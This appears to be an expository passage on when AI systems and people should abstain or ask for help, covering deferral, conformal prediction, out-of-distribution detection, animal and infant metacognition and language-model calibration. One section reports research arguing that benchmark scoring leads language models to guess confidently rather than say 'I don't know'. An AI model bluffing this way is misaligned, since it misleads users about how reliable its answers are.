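A single value of h is rarely realistic, because helpers have strengths and weaknesses. Suppose a program reads 80% of adults' scans and 70% of children's scans correctly. The radiologist on duty, who seldom sees children, reads 96% of adults' scans and 60% of children's scans correctly. With L = 4 and k = 0.5, the program should ask about adults' scans, where its 80% accuracy is below the threshold of 86%, and read children's scans itself, where its 70% accuracy is above the threshold of 50%. A program that considered only its own confidence would hand over the children's scans first, which would make the results worse.

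David Madras and colleagues proposed "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). Developers train the program using the helper's decisions, so that it learns to hand over the cases this particular helper is likely to handle better. The paper compared this with rejection learning, which ignores who the helper is. When both kinds of program handed over the same share of cases, those that had learned to defer achieved higher accuracy, and the best of them outperformed both the helper and an ordinary program working alone.

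In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag developed a simple way to train such systems. They add "defer" to the list of answers the program can give. Each training case comes with the right answer and the helper's answer. Training raises the program's score for the right answer and, if the helper got the case right, also raises the score for "defer". They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, the program learns to defer exactly when the helper is more likely than the program to be right. This rule is the asking formula with k = 0 and a separate h for each case.

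When a system should ask for help therefore depends partly on who else is available. If the hospital hires a children's radiologist, the program should start referring children's scans to that radiologist, even though its own accuracy hasn't changed. This slightly supports the constitutive social claim, because nobody could tell when the program should ask by examining the program alone. But the program only needs accurate information about its helper, which could be another program.

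In 2008, Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh set a stricter standard, called "knows what it knows" learning. For each case, the learner must either make an accurate prediction or say "I don't know". When it says "I don't know", it then observes the outcome. It may do this only a limited number of times, and the probability that it ever makes an inaccurate prediction must be low.

Suppose a ward has ten machines, and one of them sets off an alarm whenever it is on. A program has to predict whether the alarm will sound, given which machines are on. It starts with ten hypotheses, one for each machine. When all the remaining hypotheses give the same prediction, it makes that prediction. When they disagree, it outputs "I don't know", checks whether the alarm sounds and discards every hypothesis that was wrong. Each "I don't know" rules out at least one machine, so the program gives that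 answer at most nine times and never makes a wrong prediction.

This works only if the true explanation is on the list. The program tracks its uncertainty only about the ten machines, so if the alarm actually responds to a kettle in the staff room, the program may discard every machine but one and then confidently make wrong predictions.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed over several decades, doesn't require a list of hypotheses or well-calibrated probabilities. It turns whatever scores a program produces into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the steps are these:

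1. Engineers collect 99 cases with known answers that the program did not see in training.
2. For each case, they subtract the probability the program gave to the right answer from 1. If the program gave a real collapsed lung a probability of 0.8, that case scores 0.2.
3. They sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest, since 90 is 90% of 99 + 1. Suppose it is 0.65.
4. For a new case, the program lists every answer that would score 0.65 or less, which means every answer to which it gives a probability of at least 0.35.

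Suppose the program gives a new scan a probability of 0.52 for a collapsed lung, 0.40 for a fold of skin and 0.08 for anything else. Its list then contains both the collapsed lung and the fold, so it should ask for help. If it gives the fold 0.93, the list contains only the fold, and the program can answer.

The guarantee comes from counting. If the new case is drawn in the same way as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scores are sorted. In 90 of those positions, it is no higher than the 90th smallest old score, so the list contains the right answer. The guarantee holds however inaccurate the program's probabilities are, because a bad program gets longer lists.

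The 90% is an average, so the rate can be lower for some groups. If 80% of patients are adults, and the lists contain the right answer for 95% of adults but only 70% of children, the overall figure is still 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a tutorial by Anastasios Angelopoulos and Stephen Bates, notes that it is impossible to guarantee coverage conditional on the individual input for an arbitrary continuous distribution. Engineers can calibrate separately on children's scans, but only if someone thinks to treat children as a group.

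The guarantee also doesn't apply specifically to the answers a program gives without asking for help, which are those where its list has a single entry. Suppose 10 of 100 lists miss the right answer, and 60 of the 100 have a single entry. If the other 40 all contain the right answer, the 10 failures are all among the 60, so the program is right in only 50 of those 60 cases, or about 83%.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), by Allen Ren and colleagues, applied the method to robots that use a language model to plan their actions. Each next step is posed as a multiple-choice question, and the model's probabilities for the options serve as scores. The robot acts if the resulting list has one entry and asks a person to choose if it has several. The method is designed to complete the task at a success rate set by the user while asking for as little help as possible. Since the person picks the right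 option whenever the list contains it, the guarantee applies to the robot and the person together.

In the paper's example, a user tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls, and means the plastic one without saying so. If the other bowl is metal, a better language model might work out which one the user wants. If both are plastic, only the user knows which one they mean, so a robot that asks isn't showing a lack of skill.

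The study's performance results are now mostly of historical interest, because language models have improved so much since 2023. *LBAP* (2024), a follow-up, credits the study with defining the problem and a way to evaluate solutions, but calls its method a basic baseline. The newer approach also considers which actions are feasible, to bring the robot's confidence closer to its actual chance of success. The counting argument holds for any model, and a better model should produce shorter lists.

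All of this depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. If the hospital replaces its scanner, the share of lists containing the right answer could fall from 90% to 60%, and the program might keep producing short lists. It would have to detect that the scans had changed before it could adjust.

### When unfamiliar inputs are impossible to detect

Computer scientists call this task out-of-distribution detection. The program trains only on familiar inputs and must later tell them from unfamiliar ones. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) investigates when an algorithm can learn to do this. Roughly, an algorithm succeeds if its error rate approaches the best achievable one as training examples accumulate, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

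No algorithm can tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones in general if the two may overlap. Suppose half of a hospital's ordinary scans are grainy, as are all the scans from a faulty machine, and nothing else distinguishes the two groups. If 10% of next month's scans come from the faulty machine, a program that accepts grainy scans as familiar will misjudge 10% of all scans, while one that flags them will misjudge 45%. If 80% come from the faulty machine, the error rates are 80% for accepting grainy scans and 10% for flagging them. The training scans are the same in both cases because none came from the faulty machine, so the program can't learn from them whether to accept or flag grainy scans.

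The journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that even without overlap, detection can remain unlearnable for programs with a finite VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a boundary a program can draw. For the standard networks it covers, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images of a fixed size meet this condition, but there are far too many of them for that to help much. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result by removing the restriction on the type of program. Any finite set of training examples has gaps, and the unfamiliar inputs might lie in them.

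A program can avoid accepting unfamiliar inputs if they are guaranteed to lie some minimum distance from familiar ones. Suppose a single number describes each scan, and every unfamiliar scan differs from every possible familiar one by more than 5 units. After training on scans at 40, 43 and 47, a program can accept anything from 35 to 52 and flag the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar scan. It will flag some familiar ones at first, but further examples reduce these false alarms. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that a procedure of this kind can reach any desired accuracy. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known maximum size, they can calculate in advance how many examples the procedure will need.

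The program can't learn the figure of 5 units from familiar scans, though, so somebody has to know or assume it. Some detectors may do well in tests, as the radiotherapy network did, because the familiar and unfamiliar inputs happen to be far apart. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

None of these proofs depends on the learner being a machine. A doctor who had seen or heard about only ordinary scans would have the same gaps. The theorems assume that the learner has no examples of the unfamiliar, but a doctor has usually heard colleagues describe cases she has never seen. Developers can give a program some of this advantage of learning from other people by training it on examples of faulty images, though only with faults that somebody has already come across.

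### How often a learner has to ask

A learner that can't recognise every unfamiliar case could still be safe if it asked for help in every case, but it would never become much use on its own. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows how far a learner can reduce its requests for help when some mistakes are irreparable. In the paper's model, a learner faces a long series of cases. In each one, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what he would do. Every action carries some chance of catastrophe, and the learner never observes how large that chance was. But experience carries over between similar cases, so an action the mentor took in one case is almost as safe in a similar one.

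They prove that if the share of cases in which the learner asks for help shrinks towards zero, in the worst case the learner becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. So that share can't keep falling towards zero, though it doesn't have to grow.

The proof constructs a world in which small risks add up. Suppose a single number describes each case, and the possible values fall into 10,000 short stretches. One of two actions is safe throughout each stretch, and knowing which is safe in one stretch doesn't help predict which is safe in the next. A learner handles a million cases and asks for help with only 100. It has to guess in at least 99% of the stretches, so it takes the wrong action in about 495,000 cases. If each wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them is about 4 in a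 million.

Few real tasks are so patternless. Asking can become rare if the mentor's policy comes from a family of policies that is simple enough to learn. The family must have either a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an ideal learner makes even when an adversary picks the cases, or a finite VC dimension. If only the VC dimension is finite, the adversary must also be unable to concentrate the cases too narrowly. In either case, the learner has to know which family it is.

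The algorithm for these settings keeps a weighted list of candidate policies, checks them against the mentor at random moments and lowers the weights of those that disagree. Before taking an action, it also asks for help if it has never seen the mentor take that action in a similar enough case. Over time, the share of cases in which it asks and its total extra risk compared with the mentor both fall to zero.

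That can take an extremely long time. If n numbers describe each case and T is the number of cases, the guaranteed upper limit on the share of cases in which the algorithm asks for help shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the limit takes 64 times as many cases with one number per case, and about 4 trillion times as many with ten. The algorithm might ask much less often than the limit allows, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

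*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the positive result to environments where an action can permanently change later situations. A learner without a mentor can abstain but can't ask for help. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) shows that caution about unfamiliar inputs is enough under some conditions. But if every input is far from anything familiar, the learner can't explore safely, so it can't find out which actions are worth taking.

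The mentor in these proofs only has to demonstrate an action when asked, which a reliable program could also do. The mentor doesn't have to raise the learner or hold it to account. But the mentor's own actions do have to be safe almost always, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that where no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

### Why language models guess

Someone who wants a system to abstain can use these rules to work out when it should. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual ways of training and grading language models reward guessing. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

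The paper first explains how these errors arise when a model learns to predict text, even if every statement in the training text is true. It compares generating statements with an apparently easier task, classifying them as valid or not. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training source and the other half are random plausible errors. The researchers turn the model into a classifier by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

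generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. Miscalibration, δ, is the difference between how often the model generates statements above the cutoff and how often such statements occur in the source.

The proof adds up the classifier's two kinds of mistake. The classifier accepts an error only when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of all errors that it accepts is no larger than the model's chance of generating one of them. It rejects a valid statement only when the model gives that statement a low probability. A calibrated model generates low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the source. Valid statements make up at most |V|/|E| of that output, so the rest must be errors. The factor of 2 appears because half of the test consists of errors and the other half of valid statements.

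For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small, because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. If someone never appeared in the training text, a model can't tell their right birthday from the wrong ones, so it can't reliably generate it either. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such gaps are using Alan Turing's method, which infers how much remains unseen from the share of facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

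Errors can come from a poor method as well as from missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in steps, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

The theorem leaves open the possibility of a program that never hallucinates. Such a program could answer only from a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and respond "I don't know" to everything else. Its δ would be large because it would output "I don't know" much more often than the phrase appears in its training text. Calibration in this sense means matching the training text, which is different from accurately estimating whether one's own answers are correct. A model could have an accurate estimate of its uncertainty about a birthday and still output a date, because a date usually comes next in the text. The theorem is therefore not an objection to the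 formal claim.

Later training could teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave credit only for right answers and none for "I don't know". Under that scoring L is 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40, and the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. The second model scores 70 points to the first's 60, even though it gave 30 wrong answers and the first gave none.

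Kalai and colleagues propose that each test state a confidence threshold t in its instructions, deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, and give 0 points for "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points, which is positive exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, apparently a slip.) At a threshold of 75%, the guesser in the example scores −20 points, and the model that abstained still scores 60.

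Some school exams have used similar penalties, and AI researchers have tried them in specialised tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues want them in the main benchmarks, because a developer gains little from doing well on a test of honesty if the same behaviour lowers its scores everywhere else. They also want the threshold stated openly, so that a model can adjust to it and graders can check whether the model answers less often as the threshold rises.

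The argument proves that the scoring rewards guessing, but not that the scoring is the main reason models guess. Developers can already penalise errors in training, however public benchmarks score them. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which could try this itself. Giving models a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing.

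If Kalai and colleagues are right, the research community should change how it grades models to stop them from bluffing. This explanation of bluffing is social, but it concerns the standards people apply to models, which people could change at any time. Even if everyone agreed on t, the people who use a model would still have to choose L. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm in each application, but they consider this impractical for a general benchmark, where they think even an arbitrary threshold would do. A hospital can't choose its threshold arbitrarily, because its patients suffer from the errors.

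## Experiments on animals, infants and adults

Every rule for when to ask or abstain needs an estimate of how likely one is to be right. People seem to have such estimates without doing arithmetic, and psychologists disagree about how much of this ability people learn from others. Animals are a useful place to start because they can't learn what doubt is by having it explained to them.

### Monkeys that can decline a test

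Many animal studies use an opt-out design, which gives an animal much the same choice as Chow's machine. The animal can take a test that earns a good reward for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, or decline and receive a smaller reward for certain. If it values the good reward twice as much as the smaller one, it should decline whenever its chance of being right is below one half.

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, tested the memory of two monkeys. A monkey saw a picture on a touchscreen, waited, and then had to pick the same picture out of four. In two-thirds of the trials, it could decline the test after the wait, before the four pictures appeared. In the other third, it had to take the test. A right answer earned a peanut, and declining earned an ordinary food pellet.

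The forced tests measure a monkey's accuracy when it can't decline the hard trials. Suppose it remembers the picture in 60 trials out of 100 and guesses in the other 40, with a one-in-four chance of being right each time. If it has to take all 100, it will get about 70 right. If it declines some trials at random, its accuracy will stay at about 70%. But if it declines 20 of the 40 trials it would have guessed on, it will get about 65 of the remaining 80 right, or 81%. Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose than on the forced ones, so they weren't declining at random.

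An animal could also produce this pattern by learning which situations usually bring little reward, without monitoring its own memory. The first study of this kind, which J. David Smith and colleagues published in 1995, is open to that objection. A dolphin had to press one paddle for a tone of 2100 Hz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one. The dolphin pressed the third paddle most often for tones just below 2100 Hz, where it also made the most mistakes. But it had heard those tones many times, often without being rewarded, so it may simply have learned to avoid them.

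Hampton's 2009 review, *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, adds two other simple explanations for the dolphin's behaviour. The dolphin may have used its own hesitation as a cue. Or, when it had no strong urge to press either main paddle, it may have been more likely to press the remaining one. To test whether the dolphin had only learned about particular tones, Hampton suggests moving the task to a higher range, with 3100 Hz as the target. An animal that monitors its own uncertainty should immediately start declining tones just below 3100 Hz, whereas one that has learned to avoid certain tones would have to learn again.

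Hampton's own experiment has better controls. The monkeys decided whether to take the test before they saw it, so they couldn't use their hesitation over the four pictures, and they never had to choose between declining and picking a picture. The pictures changed every day, so no picture could become a signal for a hard test. As the best control, the monkeys saw no picture before the wait on some trials. They then had nothing to remember, and they overwhelmingly declined even though they had no bad experience with a particular picture to go on. They also declined more often after longer waits, when they were more likely to have forgotten.

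Hampton still draws his conclusion tentatively. A monkey might notice from its posture or level of arousal that it had not been paying attention, and decline the test for that reason. It would then be monitoring something about itself, but not its memory.

Reward learning and self-monitoring can also operate together. Rewards can teach a monkey to decline a test when its memory is weak only if something in the monkey already registers that the memory is weak. So the dispute is about which cue the monkey learned to use. Hampton calls a cue public if an observer could use it equally well, like the difficulty of a tone, and private if only the animal has access to it. The language models in Moran and Whiting's study seem to have relied mostly on public cues.

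Researchers have since added other controls. *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness* (Templer and Hampton, 2011) tested whether declining carried over to several new kinds of test. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) describes experiments that withheld all rewards and penalties until the end of a block of trials, which makes it hard to learn which trials bring poor results. It reports a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own mental processes, though the evidence on capuchin monkeys remains unclear. The evidence on rats is mixed. *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information* found that rats looked behind them for a clue more often when a task required it, but *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking* found no such behaviour in a pilot study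 of four rats.

Some of the most convincing evidence comes from studies of the brain. Subias and colleagues describe monkeys with an impaired area of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, whose judgements of their own performance did not match their memory or perception. They behaved as if they did not know things they did know. This suggests that monitoring a memory is partly separate from having one.

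The experiments show that an animal without language or human upbringing can detect some of its own likely errors and avoid them. Experimenters taught the monkeys what the buttons did, but nobody could point to a weak memory and tell them what it was. The experiments do not show that a monkey knows it is uncertain, because it could be uncertain and act on that without knowing it. The psychologist Josef Perner considers this the hardest problem for behavioural tests of metacognition.

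### Infants who ask for help

A monkey in these experiments can decline to answer, but nobody then tells it the answer. Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, tested whether 20-month-old infants would ask for help from someone who knew the answer. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes and drew a curtain in front of the boxes for 3 to 12 seconds. The infant then pointed to a box to get the toy. In some trials, the experimenter hid the toy while the curtain was closed, so the infant could not know where it was.

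The researchers divided 80 infants into two equal groups. In two training trials, they showed one group how to get help. The experimenter ignored the infant's pointing and asked the parent where the toy was. The parent waited for the infant to look them in the eye, then pushed the correct box forward. The other group had the same trials, except that the experimenter pushed the box forward and the parent did nothing.

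| Infants | Number | Accuracy when they pointed |
|---|---|---|
| Not shown how to get help | 40 | 56% |
| Shown how, and asked at least once | 24 | 72% |
| Shown how, but never asked | 14 | 56% |

Two more infants asked for help every time, so their accuracy could not be measured. Together, the other 38 infants who had been shown how to get help scored 66%, ten percentage points higher than the infants who had not been shown.

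These infants made fewer wrong choices but about as many right ones. If they had asked at random, they would have given up right answers as well as wrong ones. If a parent's involvement had just made them try harder, they should have made more right choices. They also asked more often when they hadn't seen the toy hidden and, if they had seen it, when the wait was longer. The training had taught them to ask only when they hadn't seen the toy hidden, so they worked out on their own that they could also ask when they had forgotten where it was.

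Infants who had not been shown how to get help sometimes looked at their parents too, but no more often on hard trials than on easy ones. The most natural reading is that infants can detect a weak memory without anyone teaching them, but have to learn that looking at a parent is a useful response.

The study doesn't fully exclude a simpler explanation. Asking and pointing were available at the same time, so an infant with no urge to point at either box might have looked at the parent by default. Goupil and colleagues reply that the other group should then have looked at their parents more often on hard trials too. But those parents had never helped, so looking at them may not have become a habit. The researchers also left out 51 infants, 21 of them because they never pointed to a box in training, so the result may not apply to all infants of this age.

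By 20 months, infants already have considerable social experience. *Growing Communicators*, a study of toddlers' exchanges with their caregivers, found that the toddlers tried to get information or help about five times an hour. Infants may learn even earlier that adults are worth consulting. In *I don't know but I know who to ask*, Bazhydai, Westermann and Parise found that 12-month-olds looked to the more knowledgeable of the available adults, and only when they needed information. So infants ask for help before anyone could explain uncertainty to them in words, but by then they have had a lot of practice with helpful adults.

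Reports of ignorance come later. *Gestural and Prosodic Development Act as Sister Systems* describes a study that recorded 64 American children every four months. By 22 months, a fifth of them had turned up their palms to show that they didn't know something, and by 42 months almost half had. They began to say "I don't know" between 22 and 26 months. But children who can say the words can still misjudge when they are true. Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, varied how much three- and four-year-olds knew about what was in a box. The children judged their own ignorance fairly accurately when deciding whether to tell another person what was inside, but overestimated their knowledge when the researchers asked them directly whether they knew.

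### What people may learn from one another

The theory of Heyes and colleagues could explain this gap. It covers only conscious, explicit metacognition, not the automatic kind that works even when a person is busy with something else. Explicit metacognition draws on working memory, which holds the few things a person is thinking about at the moment, so a second demanding task should interfere with it.

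In an experiment that Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump published in 2010, a computer secretly corrected some of the mistakes that skilled typists made and added others to the screen that they had not made. The typists' fingers slowed down after their real mistakes but not after the added ones. When the researchers asked what had happened, the typists tended to take the blame for the added mistakes and the credit for the corrected ones. Their typing speed therefore reflected their actual mistakes more accurately than their reports did.

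If this division is right, evolution could have given monkeys and infants automatic monitoring, while people learn the reportable kind from each other. The two bodies of evidence would then be compatible, because a monkey that declines a test does not contradict a claim about what people can report. Shea and colleagues divide metacognition in a similar way.

But explicit metacognition may not be limited to people. In 2013, J. David Smith, Mariana Coutinho and colleagues gave macaques a memory task while they judged how densely dots filled a box. The memory task greatly reduced the monkeys' use of an "uncertain" response but had little effect on their use of a response for boxes of medium density. By Heyes and colleagues' own criterion, the monkeys' uncertainty therefore seems at least partly explicit. Goupil and colleagues also think the infants in their study consciously experienced uncertainty,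 because the infants communicated it. If so, explicit metacognition begins by 20 months, which leaves much less time for other people to have taught it.

Heyes and colleagues' best evidence comes from training experiments. People usually take a statement that is easy to read as more likely to be true. In one experiment they cite, participants saw false statements that were easy to process and true ones that were difficult, and began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. In another, feedback on people's confidence in a visual task also improved their calibration in a memory task, so they had learned something more general than the visual task. In a third, researchers randomly assigned people to mindfulness meditation or nutrition advice, and the meditators became better at telling their accurate memories from their inaccurate ones.

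These experiments show that teaching can change how people interpret their own doubts, but not that people need teaching to have doubts they can report. Heyes and colleagues count the experiments as cultural learning because the experimenters arranged the lesson. But the woman alone on the island could learn the same lesson if the mushrooms she recognised most easily kept making her ill.

Their evidence from different cultures is also indirect. Students from the United States, Australia and New Zealand expressed more confidence in their decisions than students from Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan, but this is a difference in overall confidence. The thesis of Heyes and colleagues requires comparing cultures on discrimination, and they knew of no study that had done so.

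Besides the twin and cross-cultural studies, they suggest an experiment in which people receive training in judging their confidence and then work on a different task with untrained partners. If the partners improve, the skill itself has probably passed to them. They also predict that people who are good at imitating others and working out what others think will be better at judging their own accuracy. Their thesis would look weaker if these predictions failed, or if children whose parents never discussed certainty with them reported their doubts as accurately as other children.

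### Pairs who share their confidence

Whatever its origin, the ability to report confidence lets people combine what they know. In 2010, Bahador Bahrami and colleagues tested this with pairs of adults. Each person watched two brief displays and decided which contained a faint target. If the two disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer. When both were about equally good at seeing the target, the pair was more accurate than its better member alone. Frith adds that such discussions improve detection even when nobody tells the pair whether its answers are right.

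When one member was much worse than the other, the pair did worse than its better member alone. Bahrami and colleagues explained this with a simple model. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two people's sensitivities, meaning how well each detects the target. Each person tells the other how strong an impression is compared with the usual noise in their own impressions, and the pair adds the two together. This adds up the information from both people, but it also combines two independent sources of noise, which makes the noise √2 times as large. So the pair's sensitivity is

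s_pair = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

The pair therefore beats its better member only if the weaker member's sensitivity is more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the better one's. Pairs could avoid the loss by weighting each person's impression according to that person's reliability. The best possible sensitivity is then √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never below the better member's. The table sets the better member's sensitivity at 1.

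| Weaker member | Pair that adds its impressions equally | Pair that weights them ideally |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.02 |

In the last row, the weaker member still has some useful information, but the pair gives it too much weight. Both people may have judged correctly how clear the target looked to them, but they lack an accurate idea of how reliable one person's "fairly sure" is compared with the other's.

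*Does interaction matter?* found that following the more confident partner without discussion was as accurate as discussion for people of nearly equal reliability. When people differed in reliability, this rule was less accurate than discussion, in which they also considered how credible each other's confidence was. So discussion can correct part of the error in the model, though it didn't correct enough in Bahrami's most unequal pairs.

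The rule can also fail when both people are equally competent. Asher Koriat showed that following the more confident person makes answers worse on questions that mislead most people. For example, many people wrongly but confidently choose Sydney over Canberra as the capital of Australia. If two people disagree on this question, the more confident one may well be wrong.

The same expression of confidence can mean different things to different people, according to many studies cited in *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence*. Partners can partly solve this by adjusting to each other. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes earlier work in which partners' words for confidence grew more alike over time, and the pairs whose words matched more closely gained more accuracy.

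Partners may also move towards the same average level of confidence, which researchers call confidence matching. This is sensible if they are about equally accurate, since neither then dominates merely by being more boastful. But if one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and both end up saying they are 75% sure, social interaction has given them a shared scale but made both less well calibrated about their own competence.

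### Kruger, Dunning and their critics

Unequal pairs would do less damage if the weaker partner knew who was weaker. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued that people who are bad at something tend not to know it. They tested Cornell University students on humour, logic and grammar, and asked them how they compared with other students. On average, those in the bottom quarter did better than about 12% of the group but thought they had done better than about 62%. The best students underestimated their standing, though by less. Kruger and Dunning argued that the weakest students misjudged themselves because the skills needed to answer correctly are often the same ones needed to recognise a correct answer. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar, for example, can't notice when she has broken it.

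A similar pattern can appear even if poor performers have no special difficulty in judging themselves. If every student guessed the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter, who average about the 12th, would overestimate themselves by about 53 points. The top quarter, who average about the 88th, would underestimate themselves by about 23. These errors differ only because the students' actual scores differ.

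Luck on the test adds to this. Some students are in the bottom quarter partly because they had a bad day, and their opinion of themselves may fit their usual performance better than that one score. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued in 2002 that chance, together with most people's tendency to think themselves above average, could explain the results. Kruger and Dunning replied that correcting for the unreliability of the tests did not eliminate the pattern.

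Later studies used methods that don't depend on sorting people into quarters. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) compared 929 people's estimates of their own intelligence with their test scores. If the least able were especially bad at judging themselves, their estimates should have been more scattered around the trend, or the trend should have been flatter at the low end. There was little sign of either. Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths (2021) tested several thousand people on logic and grammar and compared mathematical models of how they judged their results. The best-fitting model allowed for weaker performers being worse at telling whether they had answered a question correctly. So the original explanation may be partly true, but the famous graph is much weaker evidence for it than it appears to be.

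Even if the criticism is right, people don't know much about where they rank if everybody guesses the 65th percentile. But percentiles are a poor measure of whether someone knows the limits of her competence. A student might know exactly which of her answers are wrong and still misjudge her rank because she doesn't know how well the others did.

Two follow-up experiments in the 1999 paper tested what might help students judge their own performance. In one, Kruger and Dunning showed students from the top and bottom quarters how other people had answered the grammar test. The top students realised that others had done worse than expected, and raised their estimates of their own standing. The bottom students did not lower theirs after seeing the same kind of evidence. In the other experiment, some students took a logic test and then received a short lesson in logic. The weakest of them then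 judged their earlier answers much more accurately, because they could now see which ones were wrong. Both the sample answers and the lesson came from other people, but only the lesson helped the weakest students recognise their mistakes.

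## Experiments on whether language models can predict their own errors

Researchers can test a language model much as Kruger and Dunning tested their students, by comparing its assessment of its answers with their accuracy. In an early study, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found that the probabilities T5, BART and GPT-2 assigned to their answers were a poor guide to how often the answers were right.

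Larger models did much better two years later. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested models of up to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic. When the largest model chose between lettered answers, the probability it gave an answer was close to how often answers with that probability were right. This calibration improved with the size of the model, and also when the prompt included a few solved examples. But it got much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which the model chose too rarely.

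To test whether a model could judge its own work, the researchers let it answer a question freely, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They called the probability it gave to (A) "P(True)". Without examples to follow, the model usually gave a probability near 50%. With 20 examples, its judgements were reasonably well calibrated, and the answers it rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall. On questions with short answers, it did better still when the researchers first showed it five of its own attempts. Disagreement among attempts, such as four different names for the third president of the United States, is some evidence that the model doesn't know the answer.

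Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before trying a question, whether they would get it right, which is the kind of estimate a doctor needs when deciding whether to call for help. They called this estimate "P(IK)", for "I know". A model answered each trivia question 30 times, and its training target for that question was the fraction of answers that were right, so 20 right answers gave a target of two-thirds. The table gives the largest model's AUROC, which measures how well its estimates separate the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong, with 0.5 being chance.

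| Subject of the test | After training on trivia only | After training on the first four subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems in words | 0.624 | 0.752 |

After training on trivia alone, the model predicted quite well which sums it would get right, but it did only slightly better than chance on story questions. Its calibration carried over less well than its discrimination, and it gave low estimates to nearly all the story questions. Training on more subjects improved its predictions even on the maths problems, which were never part of the training. The estimates also rose when the model was given relevant information. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model estimated an 18% chance that it knew the answer. The estimate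 rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although the model had trained only on questions without accompanying text.

### What feedback does to calibration

Most of those results come from models that had only learned to predict text. Kadavath and colleagues also tested a version trained on human feedback, and its calibration looked very poor. They corrected most of this by adjusting a single number, called the temperature. A language model computes a score for each option and then converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing all the scores by a temperature above 1 before the conversion makes the probabilities less extreme. With two options and a temperature of 2.5, a probability of 99% becomes 86%, and 90% becomes 71%.

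The same temperature worked on three different sets of questions. This suggests that feedback had mainly exaggerated the model's confidence and preserved most of its information about which answers were more likely to be right. The model had become a milder case of program C, the hypothetical scan reader whose scores a user could correct.

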